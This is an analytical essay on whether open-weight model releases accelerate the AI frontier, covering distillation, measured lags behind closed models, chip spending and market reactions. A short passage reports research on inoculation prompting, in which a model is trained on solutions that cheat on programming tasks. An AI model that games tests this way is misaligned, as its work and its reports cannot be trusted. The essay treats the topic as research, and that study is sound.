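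Training on human preferences is the best-known technique for making models both safer and more useful. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. This can teach the main model to refuse harmful requests, and also makes it much better at following instructions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

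EleutherAI's members also worked on training models with human preferences. Phang and colleagues mention CarperAI, a lab within EleutherAI that specialised in the technique, and EleutherAI later announced that CarperAI had become a separate organisation. But OpenAI had developed its version on its own models. The technique therefore shows how much safety research can improve capability, but it isn't evidence that open release caused the improvement.

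Inoculation prompting is a better test of the overlap, because Wichers and colleagues developed it on released models. In the programming experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model produced more correct programs than before training. It had apparently learned the format and the programming language from the bad examples, but not the cheating. When half the examples were correct, the model improved with all four instructions.

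A developer could use this technique to make models more honest, or to train them on cheap, flawed data that it would otherwise have to correct or throw away. Anthropic researchers helped develop the technique, so at least one frontier company knew about it from the beginning. But when the training data was Reddit posts that did not contain the bad behaviour, models that had received the extra instruction followed other instructions less well.

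Engineering research has also contributed to interpretability. Xiao and colleagues discovered attention sinks, a pattern in how models behave, while trying to make models run efficiently on long texts. The method they based on this finding let Llama 2 and other models process 4 million tokens without breaking down, up to 22 times faster than the only other method that worked. The models could still use only the most recent part of the text.

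A technique like inoculation prompting can raise both s and c, the speedups to safety work and to capabilities in the earlier calculation. A developer that uses it mainly to save money on data may gain more in capabilities than in safety.

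## Does release speed up the followers without speeding up the leaders?

Released models help followers directly. A developer that is behind can build on the weights, copy the design or train its own model on the released model's answers. It is much harder to tell whether this also speeds up the leaders. By most measures, the best open-weight models have been between two and ten months behind the best closed ones since the end of 2024, but that lag could look the same whether or not the leaders were reacting to the open models.

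### How a follower gains

Starting from someone else's weights saves the most compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training Alibaba's openly released Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, or about 4 billion tokens. Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as much text (Cloutier, Kan et al., *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

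According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the version with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the olympiad qualifying exam, not far below R1's 79.8%, while the version with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. A very small model therefore cannot learn to do everything a large one can.

A follower can also copy a published design without having the weights, as another developer did with Kimi Delta Attention. Sometimes an outline of the design is enough to get close. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, when only the broad features of its design were public. By Epoch AI's reading, the academics' system scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

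### Distillation with and without released weights

DeepSeek made its small models by combining released weights with distillation, but followers can also distil closed models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on answers from Claude. MiniMax alone allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each was about 10,000 tokens long, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

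Distillation is easier with the weights. A developer that has them can generate as many answers as its chips allow, read the model's full reasoning, and see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, and nobody can cut off its access. A company that sells a closed model can hide the reasoning, ban suspicious accounts, or offer its best model only to selected customers.

However, closed models are usually better to distil from. A developer that distils Kimi K3 can get close to its performance, but needs something more to reach the frontier, such as its own reinforcement learning or answers from a stronger model. Open weights therefore help weaker developers catch up with the best open model much more than they help the best open developer catch up with the leaders. This would change if closed companies managed to stop distillation through their interfaces, because released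 models would then be the best ones available to distil.

The leading companies may worry about releasing their own weights for the same reason. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which argues for more American releases, says these companies are reluctant to open even older models partly because they fear distillation.

### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It put the average lag of open-weight models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and later estimated a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

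For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is lenient because a model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. If the rule instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months.

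The difference in scores gives a similar answer. Open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is worth about

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The choice of tests matters even more than the rule for catching up. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that a model solves a task with probability

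1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked comparable to American models released only two months earlier. It scored 97% on one public set of mathematics problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate software into another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

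*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across 17 tests. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The analysts suspect that open developers train more heavily for public tests. Hosting could also account for some of the difference, because people who run private tests on open models often use outside providers whose versions may work slightly worse. Hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran the weights itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

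Hacking is a useful separate case because governments test it closely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It then looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on the short tasks and one nearly seven months old on the network attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

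CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar lag, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found one for the next version of the model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on the number of days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Source | Model or period | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
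| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Combined index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Combined index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subject areas | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four subject areas | 6 months |
| AISI | Leading open models, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
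| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. In the LessWrong analysis, it was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. AISI found that the lag on hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, has narrowed. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb found that the lag on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company, peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 and was about 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and find that open models took half as long in each period as in the one before to match the period's first leading closed model. Calling the lag "steady" is therefore an approximation, since it has stayed within a range of several months but no trend shows up in every measure.

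### Matching an older model is not matching the frontier

All these figures give the age of the closed model that today's open model has matched. They don't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, because a lag can be measured only once an open model has caught up. R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after OpenAI released o1-preview, but nobody could have measured that lag before R1 existed.

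In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought a sudden jump in hacking ability, with some of the largest gains AISI had seen. The estimate that GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months came from comparisons with older models, and AISI warned that it did not predict how soon open models would match the jump.

Kimi K3 shows how different the two comparisons can be. When Moonshot launched it in July, K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the simulated network attack, K3 averaged 17 steps, six more than GLM-5.2, but the best American models averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome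 browser, the best models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Followers have stayed this close with far less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho asks whether better use of compute could make up for a tenfold gap. He mainly argues that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if leaders don't get it too. If leaders and followers both become three times as efficient, leaders still have ten times as much effective compute.

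Followers could find important new methods before the leaders do. Because they have less compute, they have more reason to try risky designs that save it, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But leaders can run more experiments, and they attract many of the best researchers. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho therefore thinks leaders are more likely than followers to find the next important method.

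Followers can also copy the leaders' methods. But a follower that learned a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the work of research. Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that release their models.

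Distillation is the most promising of the options because it mainly benefits whoever is behind, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Ho points out that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but its developers used other improvements as well as distillation. In human comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, even though GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights. From evidence like this, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single subject. Distilled models also tend to know fewer facts, and their developers still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning to make them reason well in many settings.

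A rough calculation connects these savings to the measured lag. At the growth rates assumed earlier, the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A follower with a tenth as much is then behind by

ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years,

or about ten months. If distillation gives it a threefold saving that the leaders do not get, the gap in effective compute falls to 3.3-fold and the lag to about five months. This is within the measured range. The threefold saving is only an assumption, so the match does not confirm Ho's estimate, but it does suggest that distillation through closed interfaces could explain much of how followers keep up. If so, the leading followers owe less of their position to open release than the success of open models suggests.

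### What happens to developers on a fixed budget

Fogelson and colleagues model a follower whose spending on compute never grows. Suppose that methods improve by a factor of a each year, a dollar buys h times as much computing, and the leader also increases its spending by a factor of i. If both start with effective compute C₀, then after t years the follower has

C₀ × (a × h)^t

and the leader has

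C₀ × (i × a × h)^t.

The leader's advantage in compute is i^t, which grows without limit, but the follower eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, because both approach that maximum. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader usually keeps an advantage that does not fade. The exception is a measure that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

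For example, suppose the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the follower's grows 4-fold. Both start with even odds of solving a certain kind of task, and the odds rise in proportion to effective compute. After one year, the leader solves 94% of the tasks and the follower 80%. After three years, they solve 99.97% and 98.5%. Their scores are now close, but the leader fails about once in 3,400 tasks and the follower once in 65, which matters a lot to anyone who needs a long chain of tasks to go right.

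The lag in time also keeps growing in this example, even as the scores converge. The follower needs almost two years to reach the leader's one-year level, and almost four to reach its two-year level. The best open models have instead stayed a roughly constant number of months behind, so their developers must have increased their effective compute about as fast as the leaders did. Ho tentatively guesses that the gap in compute has not changed much, which would explain the steady lag without any special effect of open release.

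In the model, catching up also depends on every developer sharing the same improvements in methods and chips. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep some methods secret. The follower's methods would then improve more slowly, so it would take longer to catch up on bounded measures, but it would still do so eventually if some progress was shared.

Publishing methods makes this assumption more realistic. It could also raise *a*, if more people build on each other's work. In that case leaders and followers would both speed up, and the ratio between them would stay the same. The model takes *a* as given, so it does not estimate how much, if at all, open release raises it.

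### Two explanations of a steady lag

The lag could be steady because followers copy leaders who would have progressed just as fast without them, or because leaders move faster when followers are close behind. Suppose open models are always six months behind the frontier. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, they trail by 7 points. If it would have risen by only 10 points a year without pressure from followers, they might have trailed by 5 points, but the lag would still have been six months. The lag would also be steady if leaders adopted methods from open models and followers then caught up with the improved leaders.

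So the lag cannot settle the question, and we have to look at the leaders' own pace. R1 was an obvious shock, but the frontier did not visibly accelerate afterwards. By Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose 6 points in the three months from o1-mini to the full o1, both released before R1. It rose 4.4 points in the four months from o1 to o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The longer trend since September 2024 is close to a straight line. This is evidence against a large lasting acceleration, but the comparison rests on only four months of reasoning models before R1. Progress might also have slowed without competition from open models, in which case the straight trend would not show their effect.

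Cloutier and colleagues report that the leaders are releasing models more often, which fits the idea that they are under pressure. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with the leaders' average of 120 days in the first period of reasoning models and 213 days before that. But ECI scores have not risen proportionally faster, so the newer releases are probably smaller steps. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, so they would be under pressure even if nobody released any weights.

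We could tell the two explanations apart if something changed how close the followers are without directly affecting the leaders. If leaders respond to followers, their progress should fall below its trend some months after the followers drop back. Otherwise it should stay on trend. The United States may have created such a test in late 2026 by tightening its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, while closed developers made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips and that Chinese models could fall as far as nine months behind. It is too early to see how the leaders respond, since they will have planned their current models before the restrictions took effect.

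Companies' internal plans would be better evidence. If a leader's records showed that it moved up a training run because of an open release, the leader was responding to the follower, though the weights might not be what mattered. Axios described K3 as having jolted Silicon Valley the day after Moonshot launched it, ten days before the company planned to publish the weights. Rivals already knew the weights were coming, so the expected release may have contributed to the shock. To isolate the effect of publishing weights, we would have to compare how leaders react to an open follower and to an equally good, equally cheap follower that keeps its weights private.

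## Does release change how fast compute and data grow?

In the original argument, compute grows whether or not models are released. But companies decide how much to spend on chips, and a release might change those decisions. The best test so far is DeepSeek's R1, whose release cut the market value of chip companies by hundreds of billions of dollars in January 2025. The largest cloud companies then spent more than they had planned. However, their spending grew at almost the same rate in 2025 as in the year before R1, so any effect was too small to see in the totals.

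Even a modest effect could matter. In the earlier example, a milestone three years away arrived two months sooner when compute grew 10% faster.

### Four effects that pull in different directions

| Possible effect of a release | Growth of compute | What would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Free models cut the profits that pay for large training runs | Slower | Weights, because other companies can then sell access to the model |
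| Cheaper models get more use, which raises demand for chips | Faster | Weights, and published methods that lower running costs |
| Leaders spend more to stay ahead | Faster | Mostly the knowledge that a rival is close |
| Governments and new companies start training models | Faster | Weights, methods or an announcement |

How lower prices affect demand for chips depends on why prices fell. If a new design halves the computing needed for each answer, demand for chips rises only when people ask for more than twice as many answers. Publishing weights can lower prices without changing the design, because any hosting company can sell the model for little more than it costs to run. Each answer still needs as many chips as before, so all the extra use adds to demand.

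Higher demand for chips doesn't immediately lead to more training, because chip factories take time to expand. Until they do, frontier developers can't train on chips that are being used to serve open models.

### What a free rival does to the incentive to train

A forum post, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, works through the effect on profits with a simple model. Let f(x) be what a model that cost x to train is worth to a customer each day. If the best free model cost x and a company's closed model cost y, the company can charge the difference in value. Over m days, n customers pay

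n × m × (f(y) − f(x)).

A better free model therefore reduces the company's revenue. If the company upgrades to a model that cost z, it gains

n × m × (f(z) − f(y)).

The free model no longer appears in this formula, so it does not affect the value of the upgrade as long as it stays worse than the company's current model.

For example, suppose the free model is worth $10 a month to each customer, the company's current model $20 and its planned successor $30. The company can charge the difference, which is $10 now and $20 after the upgrade. If the free model's value rises to $15, the company can charge $5 now and $15 after the upgrade, so the upgrade still adds $10 to the monthly price.

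The result changes if the company expects the free model to overtake its current one. Suppose a free model worth $25 is about to come out. The company will then earn $5 with the upgrade and nothing without it. If the training run costs the equivalent of $7 a month per customer, the company will cancel a run it would otherwise have gone ahead with. The post concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to train or leave it unchanged.

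Readers of the post raised several objections. A company that would rather not advance the frontier might do so anyway if open models were about to catch up with it. Founders tend to believe they will succeed, so poor prospects for profit may take years to slow them down. And a government that had given up on catching up might start spending once a released model brought its researchers close to the frontier, because governments care less about revenue than companies do.

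In the example, a company facing a free model worth $25 earns nothing if it doesn't upgrade its own. An owner who expects large profits from later models may accept a loss on this one to stay in business. But the company may have trouble paying for the upgrade. When the free model improved from $10 to $15, the upgrade was still worth as much, but the company's current revenue fell by half. It would need investors to cover more of the cost, so their expectations matter a great deal.

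### How investors reacted to R1

Share prices moved mostly a week after R1's release. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or $589 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* describes this as the largest one-day loss for any company in history. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that an index of semiconductor companies fell by 9.1%. Meta and Amazon, two of the largest buyers of chips, rose slightly.

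Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, thinks R1's low reported cost caused much of the reaction. DeepSeek put the cost of computing for its base model at about $5.6 million and the cost of reinforcement learning at about $294,000. Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek also charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors reasoned that if developers could make such a model so cheaply, they would need fewer chips than expected. However, DeepSeek's figure for the base model left out earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned the company's claims.

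DeepSeek could have announced the same costs and prices while keeping the weights private. Releasing the weights probably made the low price more credible, because other companies could run R1 and measure the cost of running it, though they could not confirm the training cost that way.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a useful comparison because Moonshot also promised to release the weights but did not claim a dramatic saving. Running a standard set of tests on K3 cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Nasdaq 100 fell by about 3% around both releases, but Nvidia fell by only 4.6% this time. Shares in other Chinese developers of open models fell the most, with MiniMax down 17% and Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu AI, down 35%.

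This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that R1's reported cost worried chip investors more than its open weights did. Other events may also have moved prices. Companies were reporting earnings around both releases, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns against attributing any of these price changes to a release.

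Demand for chips grew after R1, though some investors had expected it to fall. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

### What the cloud companies said and spent

Microsoft and Meta reported earnings two days after the fall in Nvidia's shares. Their chief executives generally described DeepSeek as a reason to invest more in AI, according to RCR Wireless' *AI infrastructure investment updates from Microsoft, Meta*. The headline of TechCentral's *DeepSeek fails to deter $325-billion gamble of the century* (2025) suggests that by 7 February, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google planned to spend a combined total of about $325 billion in 2025. The companies' spending is better evidence than their executives' statements, because executives who have just committed billions to data centres have a strong incentive to say they still need them.

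| Year | Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $153 billion | |
| 2024 | About $250 billion | 63% |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | 64% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720 to $740 billion | About 78% |

The growth rate for 2024 comes from The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025), and the total for 2025 is a Financial Times count. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the 2026 plans and reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. The totals for 2023 and 2024 follow from these figures. They include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

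The companies spent about $85 billion more in 2025 than they had planned in February. R1 may have contributed, but there are several other explanations:

- Some of the increase was already on the way. Amazon's chief executive had predicted in October 2024 that the company would spend more in 2025, as the technology writer Siegler points out.
- Reasoning models and coding agents use far more tokens per task than earlier chatbots. OpenAI had introduced o1, which started this trend, four months before R1.
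- Companies believed that larger training runs would produce better models. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the importance of compute at the frontier helps explain the race to build data centres.
- The cloud companies were competing with each other and with new rivals. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

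These totals could easily hide an effect of R1. If R1 added $20 billion to spending in 2025, about 5% of the total, spending would have grown by 56% without it instead of 64%, and nobody could tell that difference from ordinary variation. If the extra money raised every leading developer's training compute by 5%, it would have brought the frontier forward by about a week, at the growth rates assumed earlier.

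### Closed products have driven spending too

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without releasing its weights. After seeing how popular it was, the four companies increased their spending from about $153 billion in 2023 to $250 billion in 2024, before R1 existed.

Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, so open models were available during the boom. But Cloutier and colleagues gave Llama 2 a combined score of only 39.9 on the tests that mattered at the time, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper of OpenAI's two main models. Llama 2 probably does not account for much of the increase.

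Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, became generally available in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues report that the company had added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue by August 2026. They also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast in revenue is real. Products like Claude Code give a company both the money to buy chips and a reason to buy them.

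Spending on compute would therefore very likely have grown fast even if nobody had released any weights. Open models could still have raised or lowered that spending somewhat.

### Have free models cut the leaders' profits?

In 2025, open models took little business from closed ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took over 95% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open models and performed only about 10% better. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers market-wide could have saved nearly $25 billion that year by switching to open models that were better and cheaper. However, OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, so its customers may not be typical.

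Taboga thinks customers stay with closed companies because they get software built around the model, reliable service and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, as well as the model itself. Switching also costs money. But some customers leave when the saving is large enough. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

OpenAI reacted to R1 by cutting prices twice within days, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The paper also describes the release of o3-mini on 31 January as a response, but OpenAI had said in December that it planned to release the model around the end of January, so R1 can't have brought the release forward by much.

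Open models have gained a lot of ground since then. These are Taboga's estimates of weekly use on OpenRouter, counting only closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the last two columns:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | The four companies' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
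| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies lost most of their share in the first half of 2026, but customers used nearly three times as many of their tokens in July as in January. This fits the idea that cheap models expand the market. The companies may still have lost business, since some people who now use open models would have paid for closed ones, but many others would have used less AI at six times the price.

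Researchers and investors disagree about how open models will affect the leading developers. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for those developers' profits. *Open and closed models are on different*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will belong to a small group of dominant companies, much like today's cloud providers, with a large market for open models alongside them.

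The cloud companies are less exposed than OpenAI and Anthropic. They can pay for chips with profits from advertising, shopping or office software, and they earn money when customers rent those chips to run open models. Demand for hosting open models is large. Fireworks, one such host, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

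But even the cloud companies are running short of cash. They and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. A company that borrows to build data centres has to convince lenders that AI will be profitable. Free models could therefore slow spending more in 2027 than they did in 2025, when the companies had more money of their own.

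### Do releases bring in new developers?

Releasing a model can attract money to its developer. Soon after launching K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, although its annual revenue was only about $300 million. Moonshot could use the money for more computing capacity, since a shortage forced it to stop accepting new subscribers for a while.

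A good free model can give other developers a reason not to train their own. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) modelled a company's decision whether to develop a model. Both small and large companies may profit from developing one when the free models are mediocre, but only large companies are likely to when the free models are good. The fall in Z.ai's and MiniMax's shares after K3 fits this prediction. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* reports declining interest in funding open models. Fewer developers are releasing models that have only been pre-trained, and some are trying licences that give them a share of the revenue.

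After DeepSeek released R1, several Chinese companies released strong open models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. Some of these releases were probably a response to DeepSeek. But Alibaba and Moonshot were working on reasoning models before R1 came out, so R1 was not the reason they started.

There is less evidence about governments. The European Union announced its AI Factories programme, which gives developers access to computing, in June 2024, before R1. Governments can want their own models and data centres for security or industrial policy, whether or not anyone releases weights. A clear case of release leading a government to spend more would be one that had decided against funding a model and changed its mind after a release.

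### Studies of openness and investment

Habibi also studied what researchers did after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. Using publication records and activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, he found a significant rise in research activity among people who worked on language models. This is some of the best evidence that a release leads to more research. But LLaMA came out less than three months after ChatGPT, when interest in language models was already rising fast, and more research activity does not necessarily mean more money for training.

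*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) examines why companies give models away. Using data from Hugging Face, it estimates that the immediate benefits cover less than half the cost of openness. It infers that companies recoup the rest by learning from other people's use of their models, which helps them make the next ones better. If so, openness could raise a company's investment by making later models more valuable. But this inference depends largely on assuming that companies choose the most profitable level of openness. If some are open for prestige or political reasons, the estimate of the long-term benefit is too high.

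Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study investment by companies that build products on top of a model. A developer that expects to keep one of these companies as a customer may charge it little at first, because experience with the model makes the customer less likely to leave. If regulators force the developer to be fully open, switching to a rival becomes easier, so the developer may raise its price while it still can. The customer then invests less in its product, despite having better access to the model. Openness can therefore reduce investment as well as encourage it. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the model fixed, so we can't infer from their results whether the developer would spend more or less on training.

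These studies explain some of the incentives, but none estimates how much more or less a frontier developer would have spent on compute without open models.

### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Meta is the only large American company to have made open weights central to its strategy and then changed course. In 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta would build generative AI into all its products and that it did not expect LLaMA to bring in much revenue soon. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give a model away without losing much income and still benefit from other people's improvements.

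Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark through its apps and an API but kept the weights private. In August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for fewer barriers to open models in the United States.

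Meta may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed. Habibi found that a model was about 10 percentage points less likely to be open for every 10 points its test score was above the best existing open model's. A company with a better model has more to sell. Meta also needs the money more than it used to. Finance.ua reports that the company spent more cash than it took in during the third quarter of 2026, for the first time since it listed its shares in 2012.

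Fitzgerald reports that Meta raised its forecast for 2026 investment twice. The forecast was $115 to $135 billion at the start of the year, $130 to $145 billion in July and $135 to $145 billion in October. Meta's decisions about releasing weights do not seem to have determined how much it spent, at least over this short period. It had probably ordered much of the equipment before it decided whether Muse Spark would be open.

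### The companies that support open weights

On 24 July 2026, eight days after the launch of K3, a large group of companies published a letter supporting open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. The signatories ask the US government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared training data and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They acknowledge that developers cannot recall weights after publishing them.

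Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips; Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out; and Together AI and Fireworks host open models for customers. Others, such as Uber and DoorDash, buy AI services and would benefit from lower prices. OpenAI, Meta and EleutherAI also signed, but Anthropic did not.

These interests are a reason to treat the letter's claims with caution. But they are also evidence about demand for chips, which the chip companies presumably expect open models to increase. Nvidia spends its own money on open models. It develops the Nemotron family of open models, and in September it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from a healthy supply of open models because people run them on its chips.

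Nvidia would benefit just as much if all those chips went to running small models in offices and factories, which would do little for frontier training. The letter is mostly about spreading AI through the economy, and it says American leadership will not depend on "one frontier AI model". So EleutherAI could sign it and still believe that releases do little to advance the frontier.

Someone also has to pay for the models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and electricity, as *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* notes. If chip companies increasingly pay for open models to create demand for chips, open release will depend on compute growth and may also add to it.

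### Open text collections

Developers can also release the text they used for training. In 2020, EleutherAI published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from many sources. Two years later, Phang and colleagues wrote that many groups used it to train language models.

Some of the largest developers used open collections in those years. Microsoft and NVIDIA took much of the training text for their 530-billion-weight model, Megatron-Turing NLG, from the Pile. OpenAI took about 60% of GPT-3's training mix from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a non-profit. The leading companies no longer say what they train on, so outsiders don't know how much they still use such collections.

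Large companies probably need the Pile much less now. At roughly four characters per token, it contains about 200 billion tokens, or 1.3% of what Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Newer collections are far larger, and the one published with Olmo 3 is more than half the size of K2's training text. But most of the text in such collections was already online, where a large company can collect it directly. The company gains the work outsiders did to select and clean the text, which could still be useful if they found a better way to do it.

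Copyright also limits reuse, because whoever publishes a collection rarely owns the text in it. The Pile included thousands of pirated books, which the site hosting them removed in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained.

The data that the leading companies value most may not be available to download. Taboga points to Google's index of the web and to the conversations and corrections that every provider collects from its customers. Open release could even reduce the supply of conversations and corrections, because when people run an open model on their own computers, neither its developer nor the closed companies see what they ask or how they react to the answers.

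### Training text written by released models

Text generated by a released model can be very useful to developers with weaker models, as DeepSeek showed with R1. A leading company needs it less because it can generate text with its own stronger model.

Followers also want text from closed models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. Closed-model companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, while many open licences allow it. The July letter defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts that developers may need legal protection against unlawful copying.

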